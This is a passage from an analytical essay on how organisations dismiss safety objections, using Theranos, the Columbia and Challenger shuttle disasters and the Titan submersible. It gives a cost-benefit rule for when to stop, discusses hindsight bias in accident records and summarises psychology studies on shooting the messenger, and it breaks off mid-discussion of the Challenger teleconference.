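# How organisations suppress safety objections, and how to judge whether a safety argument is genuine

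## What a safety objection is, and the two ways of getting it wrong

A safety objection is a claim that a system is hazardous, or that nobody has yet shown it to be safe enough, together with a request to stop, delay, test or change it. Engineers, laboratory staff and AI researchers raise such objections, usually inside an organisation whose finances and schedule depend on the system. The organisation can respond by examining the hazard. If it responds with a remark about the person who objected instead, the discussion can end before anyone has checked the system.

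Erika Cheung got an answer of that kind at Theranos, a Californian start-up that sold blood tests run on a few drops from a finger prick. She was a recent graduate who worked in its laboratory for about six months, until April 2014. The company's own device, the Edison, kept failing the quality-control checks she ran on it, so she told Sunny Balwani, the company's president. By her account, given under oath years later and reported by MassDevice, he essentially replied, "What makes you think you're qualified to make these calls?" She also testified, according to FOX Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, that he questioned whether she wanted to work at the company. Neither question was about whether the Edison measured vitamin D correctly.

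### The parts of an objection

The parts of an objection are easier to see in a longer one. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer on the team assessing the damage, pressed managers to get pictures of the wing from outside agencies that had spy satellites. The managers refused, and on 1 February Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

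The hazard Rocha described was hot gas entering through damaged heat-shield tiles, especially near the landing-gear door. He told Levin (2008), in *The Insider Who Knew*, that the high-pressure tyres behind the door were "bombs". His evidence was thin: a blurry launch video that did not show exactly where the foam hit, the opinion of thermal specialists, and some old heating tests. The harm he feared was the loss of the ship, but he gave no figure for its probability. In an email reproduced in Rocha (2011), *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, he wrote that without better pictures the analysis might come out anywhere "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked only for someone to look. In a draft memo he never sent, he conceded that his team might not reach a confident answer even with the pictures, but said it certainly would not without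 them.

The hazard, evidence, estimate and request in an objection can each be wrong even if the others are right. Rocha's draft focused on tiles, while the fatal hole was in the carbon panels along the wing's leading edge. He was wrong about that detail but still right about what mattered. A manager who disagreed could have said that the heating tests did not apply, or that a cheaper check would do, and either reply would have addressed part of the objection. Questioning the objector's competence does not directly address any part of it, and at most gives a reason to have someone else read the same evidence.

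Some organisations now have procedures that make people state the parts openly. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes NASA's procedure. The two sides first agree on what they disagree about. Each then sets out its view of the risks and impacts, and they identify the specific points in dispute. A decision follows, which the dissenter can take to a higher level. An earlier version, in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, also had the parties list the facts they both accepted. If Balwani and Cheung had drawn up such a list, it would presumably have included the failed checks. In emails that prosecutors showed the jury, Balwani himself called the results "beyond unacceptable performance", and Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, asked how fast they could resolve the issue. Cheung testified that the laboratory then ran a patient's sample on the Edison anyway,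 after an employee left out some of the data so that the device appeared to pass.

### Who objects, who decides, who checks

In this report, the objector raises the concern and the decision-maker has the power to proceed or stop. The independent reviewer is competent to examine the question, did not produce the design or decision, and does not answer to those who did.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023) separates the roles. An employee or contractor submits the objection, a panel of employees who know the subject reviews it, and a senior official decides. The official must explain the decision to the submitter, who has a say in setting up the panel and can appeal. The panel's members still work for the agency, so their independence is limited. The procedure is also slow, with a target of 135 business days for a decision, although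 managers must act on anything of immediate safety significance.

At Theranos, Balwani both ran the laboratory's operations and judged complaints about the laboratory. An outside reviewer came in only after Cheung had left and contacted federal regulators. The regulators' inspection found that 29% of the quality-control checks on the Edison fell outside the company's own limits, as BioPharma Dive reported. Theranos later voided every result from its machines and closed its laboratories.

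### The two errors, and when to stop

During Columbia's flight, one manager in the argument about the foam refused to be a "Chicken Little", after the folk-tale character who thinks the sky is falling. Rocha complained that NASA was behaving like an ostrich with its head in the sand. The New York Times' *Chicken Littles and Ostriches at NASA* (2003) fairly tells the story as one of an engineer worn down by his superiors, but each insult also describes a real error. A decision-maker can stop for a false warning, like Chicken Little, or override a true one, like the ostrich. Nobody can rule out both errors without knowing in advance which warnings are true, so a decision-maker who stops more readily will prevent more accidents but also act on more false alarms.

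How readily an organisation should stop for a safety objection depends on how much harm it would do by wrongly proceeding or wrongly stopping. Let p be the probability of the accident if the organisation proceeds, L the loss if it happens, and D the loss from delay. Suppose for now that stopping removes the risk entirely.

| | The accident would have happened | It would not have happened |
|---|---|---|
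| Stop | D | D |
| Proceed | L | 0 |

Stopping costs D whatever the truth is. Proceeding costs L with probability p, which comes to p × L on average. It is therefore worth stopping when

p × L > D, or equivalently when p > D/L.

If the accident would cost ten times as much as the delay, L = 10D and the threshold is 10%. At p = 5%, proceeding costs 0.5D on average and stopping costs D, so the organisation should proceed. At p = 20%, proceeding costs 2D on average, so the organisation should stop.

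When the risk of an accident is 20%, four out of five times the accident would not have happened anyway, and the delay will look like a waste. An organisation that follows the rule will therefore stop for many warnings that come to nothing, so a count of false alarms is poor evidence that it is too timid. "It will probably be fine" does not answer an objection, because at 20% that is true and the right decision is still to stop. If the accident would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and two engineers who put the risk at 1% and 5% should both decide to stop.

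In this rule, D has to include any harm the delay causes, such as patients going without a useful test. L often includes deaths, and weighing those against money takes a judgement that the formula doesn't provide. Stopping may also only lower the risk from p to q, in which case the comparison is between (p − q) × L and D. If L = 10D, a halt that halves the risk is worthwhile only when p is above 20%.

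That last version fits Columbia better than the simple one. The shuttle was already in orbit, so requesting pictures made sense only if NASA could have done something about a bad result. Rocha thinks a clear image would have led many people to start looking for a solution, but he grants that we will probably never know whether the loss was preventable. That uncertain benefit had to be weighed against the burden of taking a picture. After the accident, NASA arranged for outside agencies to take images on every flight, which suggests that the burden was manageable.

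### Whether a claim is true, and why someone makes it

The rule doesn't mention the objector's reasons. A safety argument is genuine if its author believes it and would make it with nothing to gain. It is motivated if its author makes it, or presses it beyond the evidence, because it serves another purpose. Either kind can be true or false, which gives four cases.

As far as anyone has shown, Cheung's warning was genuine, and the inspectors' findings supported it. But a genuine argument can also be false. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, describes a manager at the American railway BNSF who told his staff about a crash that killed an inspector who was not wearing a seat belt. Just after that, one of the workers questioned the rule on seat belts in trucks that run on rails, because he feared that a belt would keep him from jumping clear of an approaching train. Nothing suggests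 that he invented his fear, but the belt may still have been the safer choice.

A motivated safety argument can be true or false. Suppose a firm that makes conventional blood analysers, and would profit from the fall of Theranos, had published failed checks of the Edison to win back customers. If the failures were real, patients would have had just as much reason to avoid the device, whatever the firm's motive. But the firm could have made them up, and the only way to find out would have been to examine the Edison.

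Holmes's lawyers mixed both sorts of point when they cross-examined Cheung. They stressed that she was a junior employee working under a medical doctor and managers with doctorates. They also got her to agree that the failed checks used control materials and not patients' blood, and Courthouse News reported that they sought to show that she saw only a small part of the operation while the company was trying to fix its errors. Her rank has little bearing on whether the device worked. What the checks measured, and how widely the company used the Edison, are proper questions about the evidence. Cheung's answer on the checks was that if a machine gets the wrong result when the right one is known in advance, there is little reason to trust it with a patient's sample. The jury convicted Holmes on four counts tied to investor fraud and acquitted her on four related to patients, according to NPR's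 *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022). The verdict therefore did not establish that everything Cheung feared for patients was a crime.

Although motive settles little, decision-makers attend to it, mostly because they cannot check the claim themselves. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board when his grandson Tyler, who had worked in the laboratory, told him that the technology did not work. Shultz could not test it himself. He had only the word of a grandson in his early twenties against that of Holmes, who had assured him that the company went beyond every regulatory standard, and he believed Holmes. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted pictures of the shuttle and spent a day trying to find out who. When she could not, she dropped the request,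 by her own account in The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003).

In both cases the mistake was to rely on the source when a check was available. Ham could have asked at a meeting whether anyone needed the images, and Shultz could have asked the board to have an outside laboratory run the same blood on the Edison and on an ordinary analyser. The source does matter. A request from the team responsible for assessing the damage deserves more weight than a rumour, and a person's record and interests are useful evidence when there is nothing else to go on. How much to discount an interested party's warning is a separate and hard question.

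People also tend to suspect the objector's motives but not the decision-maker's. When Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes his concerns in April 2014, Balwani replied that he would have held any other employee accountable for the "arrogant and patronizing tone and reckless comments", according to SFist (2016), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Balwani was president of a company whose value depended on the device. Anyone who discounts an objector's word because of self-interest should discount the decision-maker's reassurance for the same reason, and often by more. In other disputes, such as the one over the submersible Titan, the person in charge took the warning itself as a personal attack.

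### How to read accident cases

Most of what we know about overridden warnings comes from inquiries, trials and journalism that followed a disaster, so the record is a biased sample. Suppose engineers raise 1,000 objections, each about a hazard with a 5% chance of causing an accident, and managers override them all. About 50 accidents follow. Investigators study those 50, and each file contains a warning that came true. The other 950 warnings leave little record. A reader of the files would conclude that objectors are always right, although only one in twenty of these warnings came true. If an accident costs ten times as much as stopping (L = 10D), the managers even chose the cheaper policy, because the accidents cost 500D and stopping every time would have cost 1,000D.

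The sample also leaves out objections that were heeded. When a decision-maker stops because of a true warning, no accident occurs, and the stop is hard to tell from a false alarm. Neither kind of stop leads to a commission of inquiry. So although accident cases can show in detail how an organisation mishandles an objection, they are nearly useless for estimating how often objections are correct.

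Hindsight also distorts judgment, because knowing the outcome makes the decisive warning stand out from everything that surrounded it. Investigators of the Columbia accident counted three separate requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reported, but nobody could have drawn up that list during the flight. Managers saw foam strikes as routine. *One assumption too many?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gives an estimate that foam had hit and damaged shuttles nearly 14,000 times since 1981. Even after the accident, NASA officials doubted that the foam was to blame because shuttles had survived debris damage on more than 100 missions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*. Rocha's own team, working without images, had reported no safety-of-flight issue. Rocha lists the weak evidence managers had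 among the causes of the failure.

This context changes what the managers can be blamed for. It was reasonable to think that Columbia would probably land safely, although thousands of survivable hits are better evidence about ordinary strikes than about a large piece of foam hitting a wing at over 500 miles an hour. But their own engineers had told them that the analysis could not be trusted without a look at the wing, and refusing that look was much less reasonable. A fair judgement of any such case depends on what the decision-maker knew at the time and what finding out more would have required.

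AI companies belong in this subject because they build systems whose hazards are disputed, even among their own staff, and because the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) usually decides for itself whether to proceed. Experts differ enormously on how likely the worst outcomes are, and there is no long track record to narrow their estimates. People are therefore strongly tempted to judge the objector instead of the objection.

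## How an objection comes to be taken as a personal attack: the Titan submersible

OceanGate was a small company in Everett, Washington, that sold seats on dives to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Stockton Rush co-founded and ran the company and was the main pilot of its submersible, the Titan. Builders of deep-diving craft normally make the pressure hull from steel or titanium, usually as a sphere. Rush chose a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded on the way down, killing Rush and the four people with him.

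Employees and outsiders had warned him for more than five years. His answers are unusually well documented. He made an audio recording of one crucial meeting, some of his emails became public, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) draws on company documents and the public testimony of 26 witnesses.

### An inspection and a dismissal

David Lochridge moved from Britain in 2016 to become OceanGate's director of marine operations, responsible for the safety of crew and clients. He had more than 25 years of underwater experience, much of it as a submersible pilot. Rush told him to carry out the quality inspection that ended his job. According to Lochridge's court filings, which Fortune (2023) reported, Rush gave the instruction after people at a company meeting raised "evident flaws" in the new vessel.

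Lochridge handed in a report on 18 January 2018 listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He asked that nobody use the submersible in the coming trials until the company had dealt with them. The next day he spent two hours arguing for more tests of the hull in a meeting with the chief operating officer, the engineering director, someone from human resources and Rush. On the recording, Rush says that he hired Lochridge for this careful approach to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the correct way to work is "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Rush also says that he would not force people to join his "religion".

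OceanGate fired Lochridge on 23 January. The termination letter cited an "impasse" over the hull and expressed confidence that he would soon find another position. The Coast Guard found that the company never formally responded to the inspection report.

Rush was fairly polite, and "impasse" may honestly describe how the meeting felt to him. But the word presents a question about a hull as a difference of outlook between two men. It makes sense for someone to leave a company when two people want different things from it, but when they disagree about whether a hull will hold at 3,800 metres, one of them is wrong, and dismissing either does not change the hull. Rush then offered the vacant job of chief pilot to the director of finance and administration, whose background was in accounting. She resigned, as *I don’t want to be a tattletale* (Taylor, 2023) recounts from The New Yorker's reporting.

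### The complaint and the lawsuit

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He alleged that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising safety concerns, which the Seaman's Protection Act forbids. On 25 June OceanGate sued him on six counts. It accused him of breaking an intellectual-property agreement by sharing confidential information with OSHA, and so treated his report to the government as a wrong against the company.

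The OSHA investigator later told the U.S. Coast Guard that the lawsuit had been "a big red flag". Lawyers call this kind of case a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), meaning one intended to burden a critic with legal costs. Most American states have laws against such suits, but Washington had none at the time because its supreme court had struck down the old law in 2015 and the state did not replace it until 2021.

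The OSHA investigator had a large backlog and never began the investigation. He emailed a Coast Guard contact about the case on 26 February 2018, but a forensic search after the accident found that the message never reached its recipient. Lochridge had not contacted the Coast Guard himself. In December 2018 he withdrew the complaint, citing the emotional toll of the legal fight and the lack of progress. He said he and his wife just wanted it to be over. So no agency or court ever examined the 26 items or ruled on whether OceanGate had retaliated against him.

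### The letter and the emails

Others in the industry were worried too. At a submersible conference in February 2018, several discussed OceanGate's plans, and more than 20 eventually signed a letter to Rush. The version in the exhibits on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page is dated 27 March. The signatories warned that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and urged Rush to follow established practice. Many of them knew each other through the Marine Technology Society, a professional body. Its board thought the letter fell outside the society's by-laws and did not formally send it, but Rush received a draft.

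The drafters had meant the letter as a respectful appeal. Rush called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the association, but the chairman replied that Rush could not leave because he had never paid to join.

In the same month, Rob McCallum wrote to Rush. McCallum organised deep-sea expeditions and had worked on OceanGate's Titanic project before withdrawing from it. He objected to taking "prototype un-classed technology" to such a hostile place and urged Rush to stop using the submersible until an independent agency had certified it, according to BBC News' *Titan sub CEO dismissed safety warnings as 'baseless cries', emails show*. "Un-classed" means that no classification society had approved the vessel. These independent bodies check a vessel's design, construction and tests against published rules.

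Rush replied four days later. He accepted that he was defying "submersible orthodoxy" and said that this was the nature of innovation. ExplorersWeb's *Deep Investigation Reveals Startling Details of OceanGate 'Titan' Disaster*, citing documents obtained by Wired, quotes him as writing that the Titan and its safety systems were "way beyond anything currently in use". He complained of "industry players" who "use a safety argument to stop innovation" and to keep newcomers out of their small market. He said he had far too often heard "baseless cries" that he would kill someone, and that he took this as "a serious personal insult". McCallum said that the exchange ended after OceanGate's lawyers threatened legal action.

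### Reading the reply

Most of that reply is about people, but the claim about safety systems is a proper answer to McCallum because it can be checked. Rush was relying on acoustic sensors that would pick up the sound of fibres breaking and, he believed, give the pilot time to surface. He had some evidence from a March 2016 test of a one-third-scale model, in which the sensors had given signs of the coming failure. But one model in a test chamber is a weak basis for trusting lives to an alarm, and the important question was how much warning a full-size hull would give at depth. McCallum could have asked Rush this, and an independent engineer could have designed a test.

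"Baseless" is also a claim about evidence, and Rush had reason to know it was wrong. OceanGate had tested four scale models in 2015 and 2016, and all four had failed. The strongest gave way at a pressure that the Coast Guard equates with a depth of 4,304 metres, about 12% deeper than the Titanic but short of the designers' target of 4,500 metres. In at least three of the tests the end caps seem to have failed first, and the company had since switched to titanium ones. Rush could fairly have said so in reply, but that would have been an argument for testing another model with titanium ends. His engineering director proposed such a test, at a cost of $100,000 to $150,000, and the company turned it down.

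It was understandable that Rush took requests for certification as an insult. Anyone who says that a vessel will kill its passengers implies that the person sending it down is either mistaken or reckless. In a large organisation, that implication applies to designers, testers and managers, but at OceanGate it fell entirely on Rush, who had chosen the material, ran the company and piloted the dives. This made it hard to criticise the hull without criticising him. His critics also sometimes questioned his motives and judgement. McCallum wrote of "your race to Titanic" and compared Rush to those who had called that ship unsinkable. In a private email to McCallum, Lochridge wrote that he feared Rush would kill himself and others "in the quest to boost his ego". Years later, Lochridge testified that the whole idea behind the company was to make money (Fortune, 2024).

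Rush almost certainly believed his own reassurances, since he dived in the Titan repeatedly and died in it. But his willingness to dive is almost no evidence that those reassurances were true.

### Who stood to gain

Rush's charge about the market was partly true. McCallum was an expedition service provider, according to *Consultant previously warned OceanGate CEO of safety concerns* (2023). In 2019 he was at sea with Victor Vescovo, an explorer whose own deep-diving submersible had gone through full classification. Outside magazine reported that McCallum put the cost of classification at roughly a quarter of the vessel's total. Someone who has paid that much, or who works with people who have, gains if every competitor must pay it too. The letter's signatories were also submersible professionals, and some presumably had similar interests.

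But a rival can also have a commercial reason to give a sincere warning. McCallum told Rush that he was potentially "putting an entire industry at risk". Operators of classed submersibles would lose customers if somebody else's vessel killed tourists. Only someone who thinks such an accident is likely would have this motive, so it counts in favour of the critic's sincerity.

The theory also fails to explain the objections from people who had something to lose. OceanGate paid Lochridge's salary. Engineers at the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory, which had done paid work for the company, declined further work in 2017. They objected to glass housings for the motor controllers and to what one of them called "an unproven technique on a human-inhabited vehicle". None of them would have gained market share by keeping OceanGate out.

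Even if every critic had been a competitor acting in bad faith, they were still asking for someone independent to examine the hull and test it before people went down in it. A classification society was not a competitor, so Rush could have accepted its examination while thinking the worst of the people who asked for it. If he thought classification too slow or unsuited to a new material, he could have proposed a different reviewer or a cheaper test. He had a serious case to make about the rules. In 2019 he called the industry "obscenely safe" because of its regulations, and said that they had also kept it from growing or innovating. Industry leaders later made a similar complaint to the Coast Guard, saying that a 150-foot limit on inspected passenger submersibles was stifling new business.

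The rule for weighing delay against disaster (stop when p × L is greater than D) gives a rough idea of how much that argument could justify. If each life is valued at $10 million, losing five people costs $50 million. If the delay costs $1.25 million, enough to cover the rejected model test and a lost sponsorship like the $1.1 million deal that OceanGate lost in 2019, stopping is worth it when it removes a risk of more than 2.5%. If the test would catch a fatal flaw only half the time, the threshold rises to 5%. These figures are illustrative, and a long classification would cost more than a model test. Still, Rush needed to argue that the risk was below some such threshold, and whether McCallum had clients of his own does not affect that threshold.

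### The hull that cracked and the hull that imploded

For about a year after Lochridge's dismissal, events seemed to favour Rush. In June 2018 OceanGate lowered the empty Titan to 4,000 metres and brought it back. In December Rush took it to 3,939 metres alone. The company announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering.

Karl Stanley, who owned and piloted his own submarine in Honduras, joined a dive to 3,760 metres in the Bahamas on 17 April 2019. He heard sharp cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. Three days later he emailed Rush that the noises suggested a local flaw that was getting worse under pressure. He also asked how many more dives Rush planned and what criteria he would use to continue or stop. In the reply that the U.S. Coast Guard quotes, Rush said he planned up to five more dives to gather data, but gave no criterion for stopping.

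On 29 May, six weeks after Stanley's dive, a Titan pilot shone a light behind the hull's inner lining and found a crack that ran about four feet along the carbon fibre and a third of the way around. By then OceanGate's engineering director, Tony Nissen, had also refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic. Nissen had argued with Lochridge while the vessel was being built, according to Vanity Fair (2023). OceanGate fired Nissen in July. By his account, Rush told him over lunch that one of them had to go, and that it would not be Rush. The company told its customers that the expedition was off because the operator of the support ship had pulled out, and did not mention the crack.

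OceanGate scrapped that cylinder and had a different manufacturer build a new one by a different process, though it reused the titanium domes and rings. The hull that imploded in 2023 was therefore not the one that Lochridge inspected or that Stanley heard. This makes the implosion weaker evidence that Lochridge was right than popular accounts suggest when they treat it as proof, as they tend to do by confusing the two hulls.

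The first hull cracked before it ever reached the Titanic, which supports his narrower claim that it was not ready for people, though nobody has shown that any of his 26 items caused the crack. His broader claim was that OceanGate was putting people into a hull whose strength it had not established. The missing tests show that he was right about this, and he would have been right even if the Titan had never been damaged. OceanGate did not establish the second hull's strength either. Before taking passengers to the wreck, it made only 11 test dives with that hull, none deeper than 170 metres, and it padded the vessel's record with 49 dives made with the scrapped first hull.

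The warning most relevant to the fatal hull came later, from a much less well-known contractor who worked on the expedition. On 15 July 2022, near the end of the Titan's 80th dive, people aboard heard a loud bang. The contractor passed their concerns to an OceanGate director, along with her own about the navigation system. She was told that she had "a bad attitude" and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract expired. Her attitude had no bearing on the evidence from the sensors, which had recorded a change in the hull's behaviour after that dive.

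### What the investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced the implosion to that same dive. According to its report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the carbon-fibre layers had probably begun to separate by the end of dive 80. More damage, of unknown origin, followed after dive 82, and on dive 88 the weakened hull buckled. The probable cause, according to the board, was OceanGate's engineering, which never established how strong or durable the hull was. Weak regulation and the company's flawed analysis of the sensor data contributed. If OceanGate had analysed the data properly, it would have known to take the Titan out of service immediately after dive 80.

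OceanGate could easily have seen the change in the hull's strain by plotting it against depth, but it plotted strain against time, which hid the change. Rush had also said repeatedly that noise from a hull that had been quiet would be ample warning of danger. The second hull went from quiet to noisy between the 2021 and 2022 seasons, and the company's own dive log recorded the increase.

That history also explains why successful dives were misleading evidence that the hull was safe. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concludes that damage probably accumulated with each dive until the cylinder failed. A successful dive showed that the hull had been strong enough that day, but it probably also left the hull weaker for the next one. Thirteen of the second hull's dives in 2021 and 2022 reached the Titanic's depth, and each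 made the critics look more foolish.

The Coast Guard gave much more weight to how the company treated people. One of the eight primary causes it lists for the disaster is a "toxic workplace environment" in which OceanGate used the firing of senior staff, and the threat of further firings, to discourage employees from raising safety concerns. It also found that OceanGate used intimidation to evade regulators. A Coast Guard reservist who worked for the company in 2017 said that when he warned of regulatory violations, Rush replied that he could "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

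The Coast Guard also criticised how it and OSHA had handled the whistleblower process. It called OSHA's failure to investigate in time, and the poor communication between the two agencies, a "missed opportunity", and said early intervention "may have" led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic plans. It was right to be cautious, because an inspector in 2018 would have been looking at the first hull, and the company might still have built the second. OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared inbox that Coast Guard staff monitor full-time, and the investigators recommended a formal agreement between the agencies.

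The evidence on culture calls for some caution because much of it comes from former employees, several of whom OceanGate had fired, and Rush could not answer them. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO* reported that OceanGate has since wound down its operations, and that a spokesperson said only that it had cooperated with the investigation. But the recording, the termination letter and the lawsuit do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill.

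Whether the firings helped cause the deaths is harder to establish, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention them. The best argument that they did is that an engineering director with the standing to refuse had blocked the trip to the Titanic in 2019, whereas in 2023 OceanGate had no engineering director to object when the Titan went back to sea. The Coast Guard thinks Rush left the post empty so that nobody could stop the expedition. However, the last director had resigned early that year, and the company was so short of money that it had asked staff to go without pay for a time, so it may not have had time to hire a replacement or been able to afford one.

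### Why a warning can feel like an attack

The Canadian investigators listed power dynamics and "social and psychological factors" among the things that hindered OceanGate's handling of risk. Psychologists have studied several reactions that seem relevant. In an experiment, they can keep the message the same and change only the listener's situation, which isn't possible in a case history.

In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) studied managers who doubt their own competence. In a field study at a multinational oil and gas company, managers who felt less able to meet the demands of their job asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. That is only a correlation, and managers with difficult teams might well feel less able and also hear less. So the researchers ran an experiment in which they made some participants feel less capable in a managerial role,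 then had everyone respond to an employee who spoke up. Those who felt less capable sought less input, rated the employee more harshly and were less willing to act on the suggestion. Measures of ego defensiveness accounted statistically for the difference. Since the suggestion was no worse in their case, their harsher ratings must have come from how they felt about themselves.

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who deliver bad news. In one, somebody told participants the result of a random draw. Losers liked this messenger less than winners did, although the messenger had no influence on the draw. Another experiment found that participants directed their dislike at the messenger and not at a bystander, and another that the dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected. The researchers suggest that people try to make sense of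 an unwelcome event by looking for an agent behind it. Consistent with this, participants who disliked the messenger more were also more likely to think that the messenger had bad motives. The dislike weakened when the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well.

This result comes closest to Rush's email. It describes how someone can hear unwelcome news and form a theory about the messenger's motives without any evidence of what those motives are.

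A refusal to take part produces a different kind of resentment. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies. In one, participants had to pick the likely culprit in a crime from evidence arranged to point to a black suspect. They then learned that another person had refused the task because it was racist. People who had already done the task disliked the refuser, while people who had only watched did not. A further study found that the dislike arose because those who had complied expected the refuser to look down on them. In the last study, participants who had first written about a trait or value that mattered to them did not show the dislike, which suggests that the refuser had threatened people's good opinion of themselves.

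Lochridge was a refuser of this kind, because he would not approve a vessel that his colleagues had spent two years building. Nissen was one of those colleagues in January 2018, but by the summer of 2019 he was the one refusing. People who read about the case now are in the same position as those in the study who only watched, and they lose nothing by admiring Lochridge. Their sympathy for him is no better evidence about the hull than Rush's irritation was.

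It is unclear how far these results apply to OceanGate. Participants in the laboratory mostly rated people they would never meet again, and had little at stake. Nobody in these experiments lost a job or faced a lawsuit, and giving someone a lower rating is much milder than firing or suing them. Rush had years of work, his reputation and a great deal of money at stake, which might make a defensive reaction much stronger, but executives also have lawyers, colleagues and professional habits that might restrain it.

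The case also matches each experiment only loosely. Nobody measured how competent Rush felt. Lewis (2023), in *Titan sub CEO repeatedly dismissed expert's safety concerns, emails appear to show*, reported that Rush defended his qualifications when McCallum challenged him. That would fit a man who doubted himself, but it would equally fit a very confident man who thought his critics had underrated him, and the Coast Guard describes Rush as overconfident. McCallum had formed his judgement himself and had business interests, whereas the messenger in the laboratory only read out the result of a draw, so Rush had some basis for suspicion that the participants lacked.

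A simpler explanation is money. Customers had paid for dives, and a calm executive in Rush's position might have written the same email and called in the same lawyers purely as a tactic. The experiments make it plausible that wounded pride contributed to his response, but they cannot show that it was the main cause.

Outside the laboratory too, listeners can take offence at a harmless messenger or a reasonable suggestion, so a decision-maker's feeling of insult is very poor evidence that the objection is unfair or wrong. Relying on tact to prevent the reaction is also risky. Making the messenger's good intentions clear helped in the laboratory. But McCallum told Rush that he appreciated entrepreneurship and innovation, and the industry letter was meant to be respectful, yet Rush took offence at both.

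A more reliable remedy is to let someone whose pride is not at stake judge the objection. OceanGate had no such person. Its safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and several employees assumed that Rush filled it by default. The board mostly listened to Rush's plans. In January 2018, Lochridge made his case only to Rush and people who worked for him.

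## How the burden of proof is shifted onto the objector: the Challenger launch

An organisation can discuss a hazard politely and at length and still defeat an objection by changing what the objector has to prove. The best-documented example is a teleconference on the evening of 27 January 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A little over two hours later, their managers withdrew the advice. The next morning a seal in the right booster leaked, and 73 seconds after lift-off the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers questioned the main participants, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) prints much of their testimony.

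### What the seals had to do

Each booster arrived at the launch site in segments, which workers stacked. Two rubber O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and nearly 38 feet around, sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster bent the metal and widened the gap between the segments in about 600 milliseconds. The primary ring had to move quickly enough to fill the gap. If it moved too slowly, hot gas would get past it (engineers called this blow-by), and by then the secondary ring might have lost contact too.

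Cold rubber springs back slowly. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol squeezed a rubber ring between metal plates and then drew the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The tests gave a physical reason to fear that a cold joint would leak, but they did not prove that it would, because in flight gas pressure also helps to push the ring into place.

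### The teleconference

Forecasters expected a low of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah faxed charts to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and to the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time.

The engineers relied mostly on a flight from January 1985, the coldest so far, when the rings were at a calculated 53°F. Afterwards they had found the grease between the rings burnt jet black over long arcs of two joints. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F. His argument was about the limits of their experience. As he later put it, "we just don't know how much further we can go".

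NASA's replies were mostly about the evidence. Someone pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more of it, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, thought the joint would still have one effective seal. He cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although the test device was not an actual joint. He also objected to introducing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and said it might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

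Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first backed his engineers. He then asked for five minutes off the line for a private caucus, which lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each gave up when he saw he was not getting through. By Boisjoly's account, Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

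Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials above Marshall who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument. The launch director later testified that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53°F.

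### Where the question changed

Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he and his colleagues could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review.

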